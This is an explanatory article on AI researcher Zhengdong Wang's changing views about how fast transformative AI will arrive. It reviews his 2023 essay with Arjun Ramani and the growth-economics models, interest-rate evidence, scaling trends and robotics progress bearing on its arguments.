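# Zhengdong Wang on how fast transformative AI will arrive

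## Who Zhengdong Wang is and what he has written on AI's pace

Zhengdong Wang is an AI researcher in London who writes about how fast AI is improving and how much of that improvement will reach the economy. His work often uses the terms artificial general intelligence (AGI) and transformative AI. AGI means AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work, although Wang holds that no agreed definition exists. Transformative AI, as he and a co-author used the term in 2023, means AI that causes economic growth far beyond what past inventions produced. Because AGI is defined by what a machine can do rather than by its economic effect, a person can expect AGI and still doubt that growth will accelerate that much.

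In 2023 Wang was a research engineer at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. He was still there at the end of 2024. His *2024 letter* describes the last sprint before the release of Mariner, a DeepMind agent that operates a web browser for its user, and he counts himself among the team. His current employer is less certain. In *AI's Reluctant Believer*, the notes to a 2026 podcast interview, Jackson Dahl introduces Wang as an AI researcher who has spent five years as a research engineer, but doesn't name a company. According to an unsigned summary of Wang's latest letter, *2025 Letter*, he joined a "Post-AGI team" at DeepMind. That would fit with his earlier work there, but the summary is weak evidence because it also dates a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton to the 1970s.

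### The writings

Wang publishes mainly through a long letter at the end of each year, which he told Dahl is the only deadline he sets himself. He took the form from Dan Wang, whose annual letters cover technology in China and the United States. The interview and his writings on the pace of AI are listed below.

- June 2023 brought The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, an essay by Wang and Arjun Ramani that collects technical, social and economic reasons to expect less from AI than its enthusiasts do. The two also discussed it on The Gradient's podcast.
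- In his 2023 letter Wang predicted that people will build a machine they agree is AGI before anyone writes a definition they agree on.
- The 2024 letter asks what it means to give a model a capability, and looks for the answer in the tests that researchers use to decide which model is better.
- The 2025 letter sets out what Wang calls his "compute theory of everything". In Dahl's paraphrase, it argues that a slowdown in AI progress would be stranger than more of the same.
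- The interview with Dahl, episode 53 of the podcast Dialectic, covers his change of mind and his view that progress comes down to "the model does the eval". It dates from June or July 2026: Dahl's *Dialectic* feed puts episode 47 on 27 May, and episode 53 was online by 1 August.

The 2025 letter found readers outside AI research. Matt Mullenweg, a co-founder of the publishing software WordPress, recommended it in *two links* (2026), and promised anyone who followed all its links "the most complete view of everything happening in AI". Another blogger, in *2025 letter by Zhengdong Wang*, picked out a passage on Herbert Simon, who won both the Turing Award and the Nobel Prize in economics and who treated firms as systems for processing information. Wang uses Simon to carry the history of computing back before computers, as far as the joint-stock company of four centuries ago. (The blogger still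 told readers with time for only one letter to choose Dan Wang's.)

Sometime between the 2023 essay and the 2026 interview, Wang went from thinking AGI would not arrive in his lifetime to thinking it would. He told Dahl that no other change in his timeline mattered to him. The 2024 letter seems to express an intermediate view. It describes "cautious optimists" who expected AI to reach the year's milestones eventually, were surprised that it happened so soon, and still did not accept the grandest forecasts.

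The shift is smaller than it may look. "In my lifetime" is vague, and for someone five years into a career it could mean 2030 or 2070. The 2023 essay was about growth and did not say that AGI was impossible, so someone who now expects AGI can still believe most of what it says about hospitals, building sites and planning permission.

### Three per cent a year

The essay appeared in The Gradient, an online magazine about AI. It is connected with The Economist through Ramani, who was that paper's global business and economics correspondent. He and Wang wrote in their own names, and their note at the end reads "Views our own and not those of our employers."

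Ramani and Wang were joining an argument about whether AI belongs with electricity and the internet or in a class of its own. Their Gradient essay opens by noting that the trend growth rate of output per person in the world's frontier economy has never exceeded three per cent a year. The frontier economy is the most productive one of its day, Britain for much of the nineteenth century and the United States since. Poorer countries have grown far faster for decades at a time by adopting what richer ones had already worked out, but the frontier economy has nobody to copy, so its growth rate is a rough measure of what new inventions can do. Mechanised farming, steam, electricity, modern medicine and computers all arrived without pushing trend growth above three per cent. Ramani and Wang conclude that only strong evidence would justify expecting something hugely different from AI.

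At three per cent a year, income per person doubles in about 23 years. At ten per cent it doubles in about seven. The people whom the essay is trying to cool down expect something stranger than either, a growth rate that itself keeps rising, and they have respectable theory behind them. Among the models the essay links to is one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. It treats growth as the product of new ideas:

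dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^φ

A is the stock of ideas, R is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most one, because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones, and Jones takes it to be below one. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of ideas, δ · R^λ / A^(1−φ). The denominator rises with the stock of ideas, so the growth rate can hold steady only if the number of researchers keeps increasing. In the long run, ideas grow at λn/(1−φ), a rate proportional to n, the growth rate of the research workforce.

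If AI does the research and society spends a fixed share of its output on running it, then with a constant population, output and R both rise in proportion to A. The growth rate of ideas becomes proportional to A^(λ+φ−1), so if λ and φ add up to more than one, each new idea raises that growth rate. With λ at 0.75 and φ at 0.5, for example, each doubling of the stock of ideas raises the growth rate by about 19 per cent. If φ is zero instead, each doubling lowers it by about 16 per cent, even though machines do all the research. Acceleration therefore depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find as well as on automation. This feedback is stronger if machines also replace workers in ordinary production, since output can then grow without more people.

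Ramani and Wang accept that models of this family predict acceleration, and say that the growth literature does not rule it out. They doubt whether AI will ever take over every necessary step, and argue that a single step left to people can be a bottleneck for all the others. In a footnote, they call an exchange between the researcher Tom Davidson and the economist Ben Jones "probably the best countercase to our arguments".

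The three per cent figure is a good reason to distrust anyone who infers a growth explosion from an impressive demonstration, because earlier generations had impressive demonstrations too. But how strong this evidence is depends on where the record starts. Growth at the frontier looks flat and capped over two centuries, but over several thousand years it looks like a curve that lay near zero and then bent upwards. Writers such as Paul Christiano read much the same data as evidence that acceleration is normal. The essay partly grants this by noting that there was a time before growth began. The ceiling has held since the industrial revolution for inventions that helped people do research, but it is weaker evidence about an invention that does the research itself, because there has never been one.

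### Why the authors define transformative AI by its effects

Ramani and Wang measure AI's impact by productivity growth, which they say "almost definitionally captures when a new technology efficiently performs useful work". Most accounts of transformative AI start instead from a machine that equals or beats people at every economically valuable task. Ramani and Wang think it is risky to measure AI against a list of tasks drawn up beforehand, because real-world impact may require tasks that nobody thought to write down. If AI could do everything on the list and output per person still did not rise, the list was missing something essential.

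They do not use "transformative" strictly. Early in the essay they allow that AI can be transformative in the way the internet was, raising productivity and changing habits. They say the accelerating growth that some forecasters predict is hard to achieve, and they present an AI that ends up like the steam engine as an exciting outcome.

One advantage of the definition is that a laboratory would struggle to train a model towards a country's national accounts, as it can towards a test. One drawback is that growth figures arrive late and mix AI's effect with that of ageing populations, trade and everything else, so they can confirm a transformation but give little warning of one. Another is that the definition requires adoption as well as capability. An AI that could do any job would not count as transformative in a country whose laws kept it out of most of them. This helps the sceptical side,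 since either an engineering failure or a political one would support its case.

The essay claimed that scenarios of AI as an existential threat "must clear the same difficult hurdles an economic transformation must", and called bias and misuse the more pressing harms. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people concerned with the risks of advanced AI write, objected that some of the effects that matter most, such as bioterrorism, need no economic growth. Someone who uses AI to help make a pathogen does not have to wait for hospitals to reorganise or for regulators to license anything, and a great many people could die without any earlier change in the productivity figures. The same is true of AI that escapes human control.

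The objection is weak as a complaint about the definition alone, since two people writing about growth may define their subject by growth. It is much stronger against the sentence about existential threats. Some of the essay's hurdles concern what AI can do, such as handling physical objects or acquiring unrecorded know-how. The others concern what society lets AI do and how fast firms adopt it. A dangerous system has to clear some of the first group, though perhaps not all, since designing a pathogen does not require a robot that can tie shoelaces. It can skip most of the second group, so slow adoption gives very little reason to feel safe, though it is a reason to expect slow growth.

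The commenter still saw some merit in the authors' argument, and thought that an AI able to threaten humanity's existence could probably also transform the economy. If so, evidence that AI is technically far from transforming the economy is also some evidence that it is far from threatening humanity's existence. It is weaker evidence that smaller disasters are far off.

### How readers received the essay

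A reader called David posted a link to the essay on the forum under his own title. He called the essay "pretty shallow" but said most of its lines of thought were "worth thinking through". Either Ramani or Wang thanked him, wrote "Better title than ours :)" and asked him to paste in the full text.

"Shallow" is a fair description, and the authors had more or less said so themselves. They wrote that they would often point to original sources instead of going through the arguments in depth, and that their only contribution was to arrange other people's ideas into a single case. This gives a newcomer a quick overview of the sceptical literature, but it also leaves out the assumptions behind some claims. One example is the essay's figure for the cost of scaling, which means improving models by adding compute and data. When the commenter called the figure plainly false, the authors answered that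 it needed context the essay had left out.

The same commenter made a more general criticism, that the essay shifts from claiming that several obstacles may exist and cannot yet be dismissed to claiming that AI must overcome every one of them before growth can take off. Evidence for the first claim does not establish the second, because some of the obstacles may be the same problem under different names, and others may not matter. The authors agreed that some obstacles overlap, but replied that within their framework any genuine obstacle could hold back growth, and that past inventions had disappointed for this reason. The reply is sound if the obstacle is both genuine and essential, but the essay mostly shows that its obstacles are possible.

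Still, the commenter thought the section on social and economic barriers was probably right. The authors called their view inconclusive and said they were happy to offer intuitions that would temper expectations.

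## The 2023 economic case: bottlenecks and slow adoption

Ramani and Wang's economic argument in The Gradient starts with the economist William Baumol, who noticed in the 1960s that some kinds of work get more productive every decade while others hardly change. A factory needs fewer workers per television than it used to, but a Schubert string quartet, the example that Baumol and William Bowen made famous, still needs four players. The players' pay has to keep roughly in step with pay elsewhere or they will find other work, so concerts become more expensive relative to televisions. If people still want concerts, the slow-improving part of the economy takes a growing share of spending and drags down average growth, a pattern known as the Baumol effect.

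The essay cites Eric Helland and Alex Tabarrok, who use the Baumol effect to explain why food and televisions became cheap while health care and education took a growing share of household budgets. It also cites Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson, who found in American data that uneven innovation across sectors had slowed overall productivity growth.

### Think-pieces and buildings

Ramani and Wang illustrate the point with an economy that does two things, writing think-pieces and constructing buildings. AI speeds up the writing but not the construction. They say that making writers 100 times faster might only double the size of the economy, but they don't show the calculation.

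The simplest assumptions that give their answer are that people want the two goods in fixed proportion and that workers can move freely between the sectors. Let s be the share of workers who write at the start, and k the speed-up. A bundle of writing and building that used to take one unit of labour now takes s/k units for the writing and 1 − s for the building. The economy therefore grows by a factor of

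1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

With s at 0.5 and k at 100, the factor is 1.98, and even infinitely fast writing would only raise it to 2. With s at 0.9 and k still at 100, it is 9.2. Once the speed-up is large, the factor depends mostly on how much of the economy's work AI covers, and making AI even better at writing adds almost nothing. In the half-and-half case, 99 per cent of workers end up in construction. If they could not move there, the economy would not grow at all, because the number of buildings would not rise along with the number of think-pieces.

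This example is meant to temper expectations, but it still allows for a lot of growth. A doubling over 20 years is 3.5 per cent a year, above the three per cent that no frontier economy has sustained, and that excludes every other source of growth. Spread over 50 years, it is only 1.4 per cent a year. A 9.2-fold rise over 20 years would be nearly 12 per cent a year. The example contains no dates, so we can't tell from it which of these rates to expect. It does show that the fast growth ends once writing costs next to nothing, because the economy can then grow only as fast as builders improve.

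The result also depends on whether people will take more of one good in place of the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, the percentage by which the mix of purchases shifts when relative prices change by one per cent. Fixed proportions mean a σ of zero. The general formula is (s·k^(σ−1) + 1 − s)^(1/(σ−1)), which becomes k^s when σ is exactly one. For s = 0.5 and k = 100 it gives:

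| Elasticity of substitution | Growth of the economy | Workers still writing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.98-fold | 1% |
| 0.5 | 3.3-fold | 9% |
| 1 | 10-fold | 50% |
| 2 | 50.5-fold | 99% |

The essay's doubling corresponds to the top row, which uses the harshest possible assumption. The essay acknowledges in a footnote that the exact numbers depend on how demand responds to prices and incomes. Above an elasticity of one, the Baumol effect reverses and workers move into the sector that AI has sped up. Most estimates for whole economies are below one, which favours the sceptics, but over time people find unforeseen substitutes, such as video calls, which replace some office space.

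### Automating most of research, or all of it

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied Baumol's reasoning to the production of ideas. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, they argue that growth is limited by whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve".

Ramani and Wang imagine research with two steps, summarising papers and pipetting fluids into test tubes. If AI does the first instantly and people still do the second, research gets a one-time speedup equal to the time the summaries used to take. After that, it grows only as fast as the supply of pipetting. Once AI can pipette too, the feedback loop that produces accelerating growth can begin. The last one per cent of automation can therefore matter more than the first ninety-nine. Matt Clancy, whom the essay quotes, compares invention to a class project in which nobody may leave until everyone has finished,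 and concludes that partial automation brings "no acceleration at all". This follows from the assumptions as a claim about the long run, but it is misleading about the next few decades, because an economy can speed up a great deal as it goes from ten per cent automated to ninety.

Ramani and Wang recommend Tom Davidson's growth model, and Ben Jones's review of it, as the countercase to their own. In his 2021 report, Davidson considers full automation, where AI can replace people in making both goods and ideas, and finds that explosive growth is then a real possibility. Bottlenecks don't answer this argument, because no task would be left for AI to get stuck on. A sceptic has to argue that full automation won't happen, or won't happen soon.

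Ben Jones also co-wrote the Aghion paper, which allows for explosive growth if AI fully automates both kinds of production. So the two sides share much of their theory, but they disagree about whether some essential task will still need people. Sceptics can point out that every earlier machine left such tasks to people. But when earlier machines took over a task, people moved to work that no machine could do, and an AI that matched people at nearly everything could do that work too.

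### What newer models predict

Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026) make the most detailed recent attempt to quantify this in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. They model the economy as a long list of tasks, each done by people or machines, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between tasks. If AI did everything that software now does, infinitely well, output would rise by less than two per cent, because software is only about two per cent of GDP. Half of all paid work accounts for a third of GDP, and if AI did that work infinitely well, output would rise by about 18 per cent.

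That second figure assumes that nothing else changes, so the displaced workers produce nothing elsewhere. If they moved into the remaining work and were as productive there as the people and machines already doing it, the gain would be closer to 78 per cent. Much of the difference between a modest gain and a large one therefore depends on how easily workers can change occupations, for example from accountant to electrician.

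Jones and Tonetti also compare permanent bottlenecks with full automation. If people must always do five per cent of tasks and machines do the rest infinitely well, output rises about 3.6-fold and growth then falls to the rate at which people improve at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at half a per cent a year. If machines eventually do every task, growth explodes.

They then simulate two futures. In one, machines keep improving as they have across American private business, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent above their old trend. In the other, the whole economy improves like the computer industry. Growth passes six per cent by 2030 and approaches ten by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. In the slow future, runs with and without a permanent bottleneck look the same for 75 years, so no one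 alive today could tell from growth figures alone which kind of economy they are in.

These numbers are uncertain because Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over and when, a step they call "heroic". If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT's answers imply, Jones and Tonetti's minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than workers drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

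Critics say the model leaves out what is new about AI. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, notes that it spreads innovation evenly across tasks, whereas inventors have strong reason to target the bottlenecks. The Baumol effect increases their reward, since whoever speeds up construction when everything else is cheap will get very rich. Yet health care and construction have been expensive for decades, and the reward has not yet been enough to change that. Coey also wants the model to include digital workers, a kind of labour that firms could multiply by buying more chips.

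*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) derives full automation in the long run even when tasks cannot easily replace one another, provided that the returns to extra data don't diminish too sharply, but it gives no date. In the blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the author expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in the fastest case that Jones now considers.

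The economists have moved some way from the 2023 position. Jones and Tonetti expect growth to accelerate for at least 50 years, even in their slow case. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones adds that bottlenecks may delay AI's benefits while bringing its dangers sooner, because damage to a single link can break a chain. For example, an AI that is superhuman only at software could help someone hack a virology laboratory.

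Another paper, *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), identifies human checking as the final bottleneck. AI might do 99 per cent of the work, but the rest would still need human approval. This bottleneck would exist partly because people insisted on it, which connects it to the essay's other economic argument, slow adoption.

### Technology that works and goes unused

Diffusion, the spread of a working technology through firms and countries, can take decades or stall. Ramani and Wang cite Comin and Mestieri, who found that differences in how intensively countries used new technologies explain much of the variation in incomes in the twentieth century. In 1954 enthusiasts promised that nuclear power would make electricity "too cheap to meter", but its share of the world's primary energy has not grown since the 1990s. London Underground drivers earn close to twice the national median, although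 the technology to automate some or all of their work has existed for decades.

AI can also add to the obstruction. In an example the essay borrows from the journalist Callum Williams, a resident who opposes a building project has GPT-4 write a 1,000-page objection in five minutes, and a planner then has to answer it.

Ramani and Wang's cases are real, but they chose them because adoption failed, and it would be just as easy to list technologies that spread quickly. The cases are better evidence that politics can hold back one sector than that it can hold back growth everywhere. Housing, energy, transport and health care, the heavily regulated sectors that Ramani and Wang worry about, make up a little over a third of American GDP. If AI made everything else free and did nothing for these, then under the fixed-proportions formula the economy could still grow to almost three times its size,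 as long as workers could move into the regulated sectors. Reaching that limit in 20 years would mean growth of about 5.6 per cent a year.

Adoption so far looks more like the essay's picture than like that one. A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), though the share is above 60 per cent among computing and publishing firms. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37 per cent of companies reported some effect on operating profit, no more than before. Such surveys count a firm as a user whether it has rebuilt itself around AI or only drafts occasional emails with it, so they don't measure how intensively firms use AI, which Comin and Mestieri found so important. Profits are an imperfect guide too, since competition can force firms to pass the gains on to customers.

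Economy-wide growth has not departed from its trend either. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March, the economist Basil Halperin put current American growth at two or three per cent, below the 4.2 per cent at which Jones and Tonetti's fast scenario begins.

### The last few cases

Some jobs are hard to automate because they involve rare situations that are missing from the training data or too risky to hand over. The 2023 essay's main examples are radiology and driving. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had told hospitals to stop training radiologists, but job postings for them reached a record in 2021. Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders collected 31 predictions about self-driving cars that industry insiders had made since 1960. All 27 predictions whose deadlines had passed were wrong, and eight were Elon Musk's.

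Waymo, a sister company of Google, now sells rides in several American cities in cars with nobody at the wheel, so the essay's quotation about a comprehensive failure to make "AI drivers" is out of date. The 27 failures were evidence that insiders set their dates too early, which is a reason for caution about their new dates, but not that driverless cars would never arrive. Driverless taxis still operate city by city, and most professional drivers still have work. The essay's radiology example has held up better. In 2016 Hinton said AI would overtake radiologists within five years, perhaps ten. Even the longer deadline has now passed, and hospitals still train radiologists. Reading scans is only part of their job, and somebody has to take responsibility for the diagnosis.

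Ramani and Wang apply similar caution to an estimate by OpenAI's economists that about 19 per cent of jobs have at least half their tasks "exposed" to GPT-4 and the software built on it. They point out that more than 80 per cent of workers therefore have less than half their tasks exposed, which is far from full automation. This follows, but the figure is less reassuring than it seems because that group can include workers with 49 per cent of their tasks exposed. The estimate also covered only what GPT-4 and its applications might reach in 2023, so it is weak evidence about the limits of much stronger models.

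### Paying for the human

The essay's most durable bottleneck may be that people value some things because a person made or did them. Chess has boomed even though computers have beaten the best players for decades. If AI makes everything else cheap, Ramani and Wang expect human work to earn a growing "human premium", which would slow growth as Baumol's string quartet does. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that may stay with people include professional sport and running a kindergarten classroom.

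Better AI does not remove this bottleneck. How much it would hold back growth depends on how much people spend on human work, which can't be determined from a few vivid cases like chess. It is also an odd reason for disappointment. People who spend most of their income on live music and human teachers because food, medicine and housing cost almost nothing are well off, whatever the growth rate. Coey (2025) makes the general point that slow overall growth from the Baumol effect is compatible with radical change across much of the economy and large gains in living standards. Because the essay defines transformation by growth, it would not count such a change as transformative.

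### The test from interest rates

Near its end the essay brings in financial markets as a witness. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish had argued in January 2023 that if investors expected transformative AI soon, real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, would be high. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. Less saving pushes rates up. In its simplest form the relation is

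r ≈ ρ + γg + p

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption and p is the yearly chance of extinction. The number γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. With γ at 2, a common choice, raising expected growth from two per cent to ten adds 16 percentage points to the real interest rate.

Interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low in 2023. Chow and his co-authors took this to mean that either transformative AI was decades away or markets were badly wrong. Ramani and Wang wrote "Markets agree," accepting the first interpretation.

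Real interest rates are no longer low. In August 2026 the US Treasury sold 30-year inflation-protected bonds at a real yield of 2.973 per cent, the highest in nearly 25 years according to TipsWatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026). The ten-year real yield was 2.91 per cent on 2 December, up 1.06 points in a year, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). Even if AI caused all of that rise, it would imply, under the formula, about half a point of extra yearly growth or a one per cent yearly risk of extinction. That much extra growth would not be an explosion, though the extinction risk would be alarming.

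AI probably did not cause all of the rise in interest rates. Reuters' *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* describes AI companies and governments competing for the same savings. Borrowing to build data centres raises rates even if AI never transforms the economy. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blames government deficits because long-term yields barely moved in a November week when AI shares fell sharply, though one week is thin evidence. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, studied several years and found that their estimates of the long-run real rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points around AI news, while the overall trend was upward. Their data stop at the end of 2025, before the latest climb.

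*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) reports a more awkward finding for the test. It covers 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed down for weeks. They fell mainly around releases after which forecasters expected AGI sooner. Under the simple formula, this would mean that good news about AI made investors expect slower growth, or a lower chance of extinction or of limitless abundance.

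Low interest rates could also be consistent with fast growth. Kung and Paron argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster growth would raise tax revenue much more than spending, which makes government debt safer and lowers the yield that investors demand. In a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, 2026), growth jumps from two per cent to 11 per cent while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. In models of this kind, the gains go mostly to people who own risky assets, and the households whose saving sets the price of safe bonds may expect to consume less.

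If Maresca is right, low rates in 2023 were never good evidence that transformative AI was far off. Halperin still thinks the test works as a rough check on extreme forecasts. He told the Mercatus podcast that growth of 10 or 30 per cent would push rates up enormously, and that investors show no confidence in anything like it within the next ten years and perhaps the next 20. Growth of 5 per cent, which he said would be astounding, would be hard to detect in interest rates.

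## The technical limits he saw in 2023 and the case from computing power

The economic obstacles Ramani and Wang described would hold back growth even if AI kept improving, while the technical obstacles were reasons to expect AI itself to stall. Most of the technical obstacles have turned out much weaker than they looked in 2023, though robots still lag well behind language models.

### Another factor of ten

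In The Gradient, Ramani and Wang wrote that another tenfold rise in compute would need hundreds of billions of dollars of extra hardware, and they quoted the research firm SemiAnalysis, which thought this impractical. AI companies exceeded that tenfold rise within about two years. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 arithmetic operations, and that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26, more than 20 times as many.

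The SemiAnalysis warning was about dense models, which use the whole network to process every word. A "mixture of experts" model sends each word through only a few parts of the network, so it can grow without a matching increase in computation per word. According to its title, the article would also explain how GPT-4 would get past the limit. Ramani and Wang printed that title in a caption but left the point out of their argument.

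Investors also proved willing to pay. Anthropic alone has disclosed commitments to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026).

Ramani and Wang were closer to right about GPT-5. After OpenAI said it would not train that model for some time, they guessed that the company saw more promise in human tinkering than in scale alone. Eighteen months later, Wang observed in the *2024 letter* that laboratories had spent the year promoting new capabilities, such as reasoning, more than the size of their models.

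### Running out of text

The essay also cited a forecast by Villalobos and colleagues that high-quality text might run out by 2026. That year is nearly over and models are still improving. The forecasters moved the date in 2024 to between 2026 and 2032.

Ramani and Wang doubted that machine-written text could fill the gap, because Shumailov and colleagues had found that models degrade when they train repeatedly on their own output. Rare cases disappear first, and each generation of models copies the last one's mistakes. But this happens when nobody filters the output. A computer can check programs and arithmetic and discard the failures, so a model can produce its own training data in those subjects.

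By 2024 Wang thought the fear of a data shortage was greatly exaggerated. He argued, following the economist Tyler Cowen, that supply responds to demand. Driverless cars gather more data as they drive, and companies that want AI to use a computer will pay for simulated environments where it can practise. By the end of 2025, several start-ups were building replicas of Amazon and Gmail for this purpose, according to an article listed in gwern.net's *‘RL scaling’ directory*.

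Ramani and Wang drew the opposite lesson from a similar example in their 2023 essay. An engineer had told The Verge about paying up to $300 for a single Socratic dialogue, and they took this as a sign that people would remain a limiting factor. It is equally a sign that people will write such dialogues if they are paid. The later reading has held up better so far, at least for data that people can produce quickly to order.

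### Transformers and sudden abilities

The essay cited two papers on problems that are hard for Transformers, the network design used in nearly all large language models. Delétang and colleagues tested whether networks could apply a rule to inputs longer than those they had trained on, and Transformers failed at tasks as simple as telling whether a string contains an even number of ones. Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59 per cent of the time.

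One reason is that a Transformer does a fixed amount of calculation before it produces each word. Another is that errors accumulate. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it gets a ten-step answer right with probability p^10:

| Accuracy on each step | Accuracy on the ten-step answer |
|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in 2024, loosen both constraints. They write out intermediate steps, so a hard question gets more calculation than an easy one, and they can go back and correct a mistake. In his 2024 letter, Wang describes o1 and its successor o3 as matching the best humans on mathematics and coding tests. A Transformer that has to answer without writing out steps still has both constraints, but few people now use one that way for hard problems.

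The table also helps explain why Ramani and Wang were skeptical of "emergent" abilities, which seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the suddenness often comes from how researchers score the models. A model that improves steadily on each step can seem to leap forward on a test that gives no credit for partly correct answers. Ramani and Wang used this to question whether large models would keep surprising people. But steady improvement is also easier to extrapolate, so the finding helps forecasters who expect progress to continue.

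Recent progress does look fairly steady on the available measurements. The research group METR times skilled people on software tasks and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *Reflections on 2025*, Albanie (2025) gives this length as about five minutes for the best model of early 2024 and four hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, with wide error bars. That is nearly six doublings in under two years. Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many tests into one scale, had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Its November 2026 record of 174, reported in *The Epoch Brief*, was above that trend.

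Another hurdle in the essay was that models might confuse cause and effect. Ortega and colleagues had shown that a model trained to imitate an expert can draw false conclusions from its own actions. Suppose the expert knows which of two boxes holds a prize and always opens that one. The model lacks this information, so it opens a box at random, then infers that the prize is inside because the opened box always held the prize in its training data. Learning by trial and error avoids this error, because the model learns from the results of its own choices. But in 2023 Ramani and Wang thought researchers could get the full benefit of either massive training on text or learning from interaction, not both. Companies now combine the two in reasoning models, which they train first on text and then with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and receives a score.

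### Robots

Ramani and Wang thought it highly unlikely that growth could accelerate greatly unless AI got better at handling physical things. They gave tying shoelaces as an example of an "easy" problem that was still unsolved. Google DeepMind's ALOHA Unleashed system tied them in 2024 after training on thousands of demonstrations by human operators, though it was less reliable when the shoe and laces started out messy. The essay also counted "AI walkers" among the failures, but robots have made more progress on walking, and in 2025 a humanoid robot completed a half-marathon in Beijing.

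Scarce data is a large part of the difficulty. The roboticist Eric Jang estimates that a typical training collection in 2026 has millions of hours of video from a person's point of view, hundreds of thousands of hours from hand-held grippers, and only tens of thousands of hours from robots under human control, or one to ten years of continuous experience. Companies are again finding substitutes for scarce data, but most of these show human hands rather than the robot that has to do the job.

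It is unclear whether robots will improve with scale as language models did. The blogger jimchris, in *Why General-Purpose Robots Cannot Be Pretrained*, describes early systems such as Gato and RT-1 as bets that robots would, and says researchers have since had to redesign both models and data collection repeatedly. The chief scientist of the Chinese company Agibot says in KrASIA's *Robotics will not get its “GPT moment” by following LLMs* that the main problem is getting models, data and infrastructure to improve one another in real use. *When Bits Hit Atoms* adds that extra chips cannot make the physical world run faster, and that a robot cannot reset the world after a mistake. Simulation avoids some of these limits and has helped a lot with walking, but a soft shoelace is harder to simulate than a hard floor.

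### Laws that people work to keep true

By the end of 2024 Wang had a general reply to predictions that scaling would hit a wall. He treats Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as a target. Gordon Moore drew a line on a graph and the industry worked to stay on it. When chipmakers could no longer raise clock speeds much, they put several processors on each chip, so anyone who watched only clock speed would have thought progress had stopped.

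Wang takes the same view of scaling laws, which relate a language model's error to its size and training data. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper of 2022 gives a well-known version:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's error in predicting text, N is the number of adjustable values in the network and D is the amount of training text. E is the error that no model can avoid, and A and B are constants. The paper estimated α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. These values imply that if researchers split their compute optimally between a bigger model and more text, ten times the compute removes about 30 per cent of the avoidable error. Halving the avoidable error takes about 90 times the compute. Steady progress along this curve therefore requires compute to grow exponentially.

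The Chinchilla paper improved on an earlier scaling law by Kaplan and colleagues, partly by correcting a setting that controls how fast a model learns during training. Wang says scaling would already have levelled off without this discovery. When bigger training runs became too expensive, researchers sought gains by letting a model think for longer. He imagines OpenAI first drawing the graph it wanted and then working to produce it.

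The history of Moore's law supports this argument less than Wang's short version suggests. In 1965, Moore forecast that the number of components on a chip would double every year. The industry achieved this for a decade, according to the Computer History Museum's *Moore's Law@50*, and in 1975 Moore slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years. Over ten years, the first rate multiplies the number of components by 1,024 and the second by 32. Mollick (2006) finds it hard to reconcile the law's reputation as a reliable measure with its record. People can say a trend has continued for a very long time if they may change both its slope and what it measures. The law's survival is therefore good evidence that progress will continue in some form, but weak evidence about how fast.

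### The compute theory of everything

Samuel Albanie, another DeepMind researcher, probably coined the phrase "compute theory of everything", which Dahl attributes to Wang. The phrase is in the subtitle of Albanie's review of 2025 and heads one of its three parts. *The Compute Theory of Everything*, in the investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives, also says that he coined it. Wang did contribute to the idea. Albanie thanks "ZD" in a footnote for technical criticism of the framing and recommends his writing on the subject.

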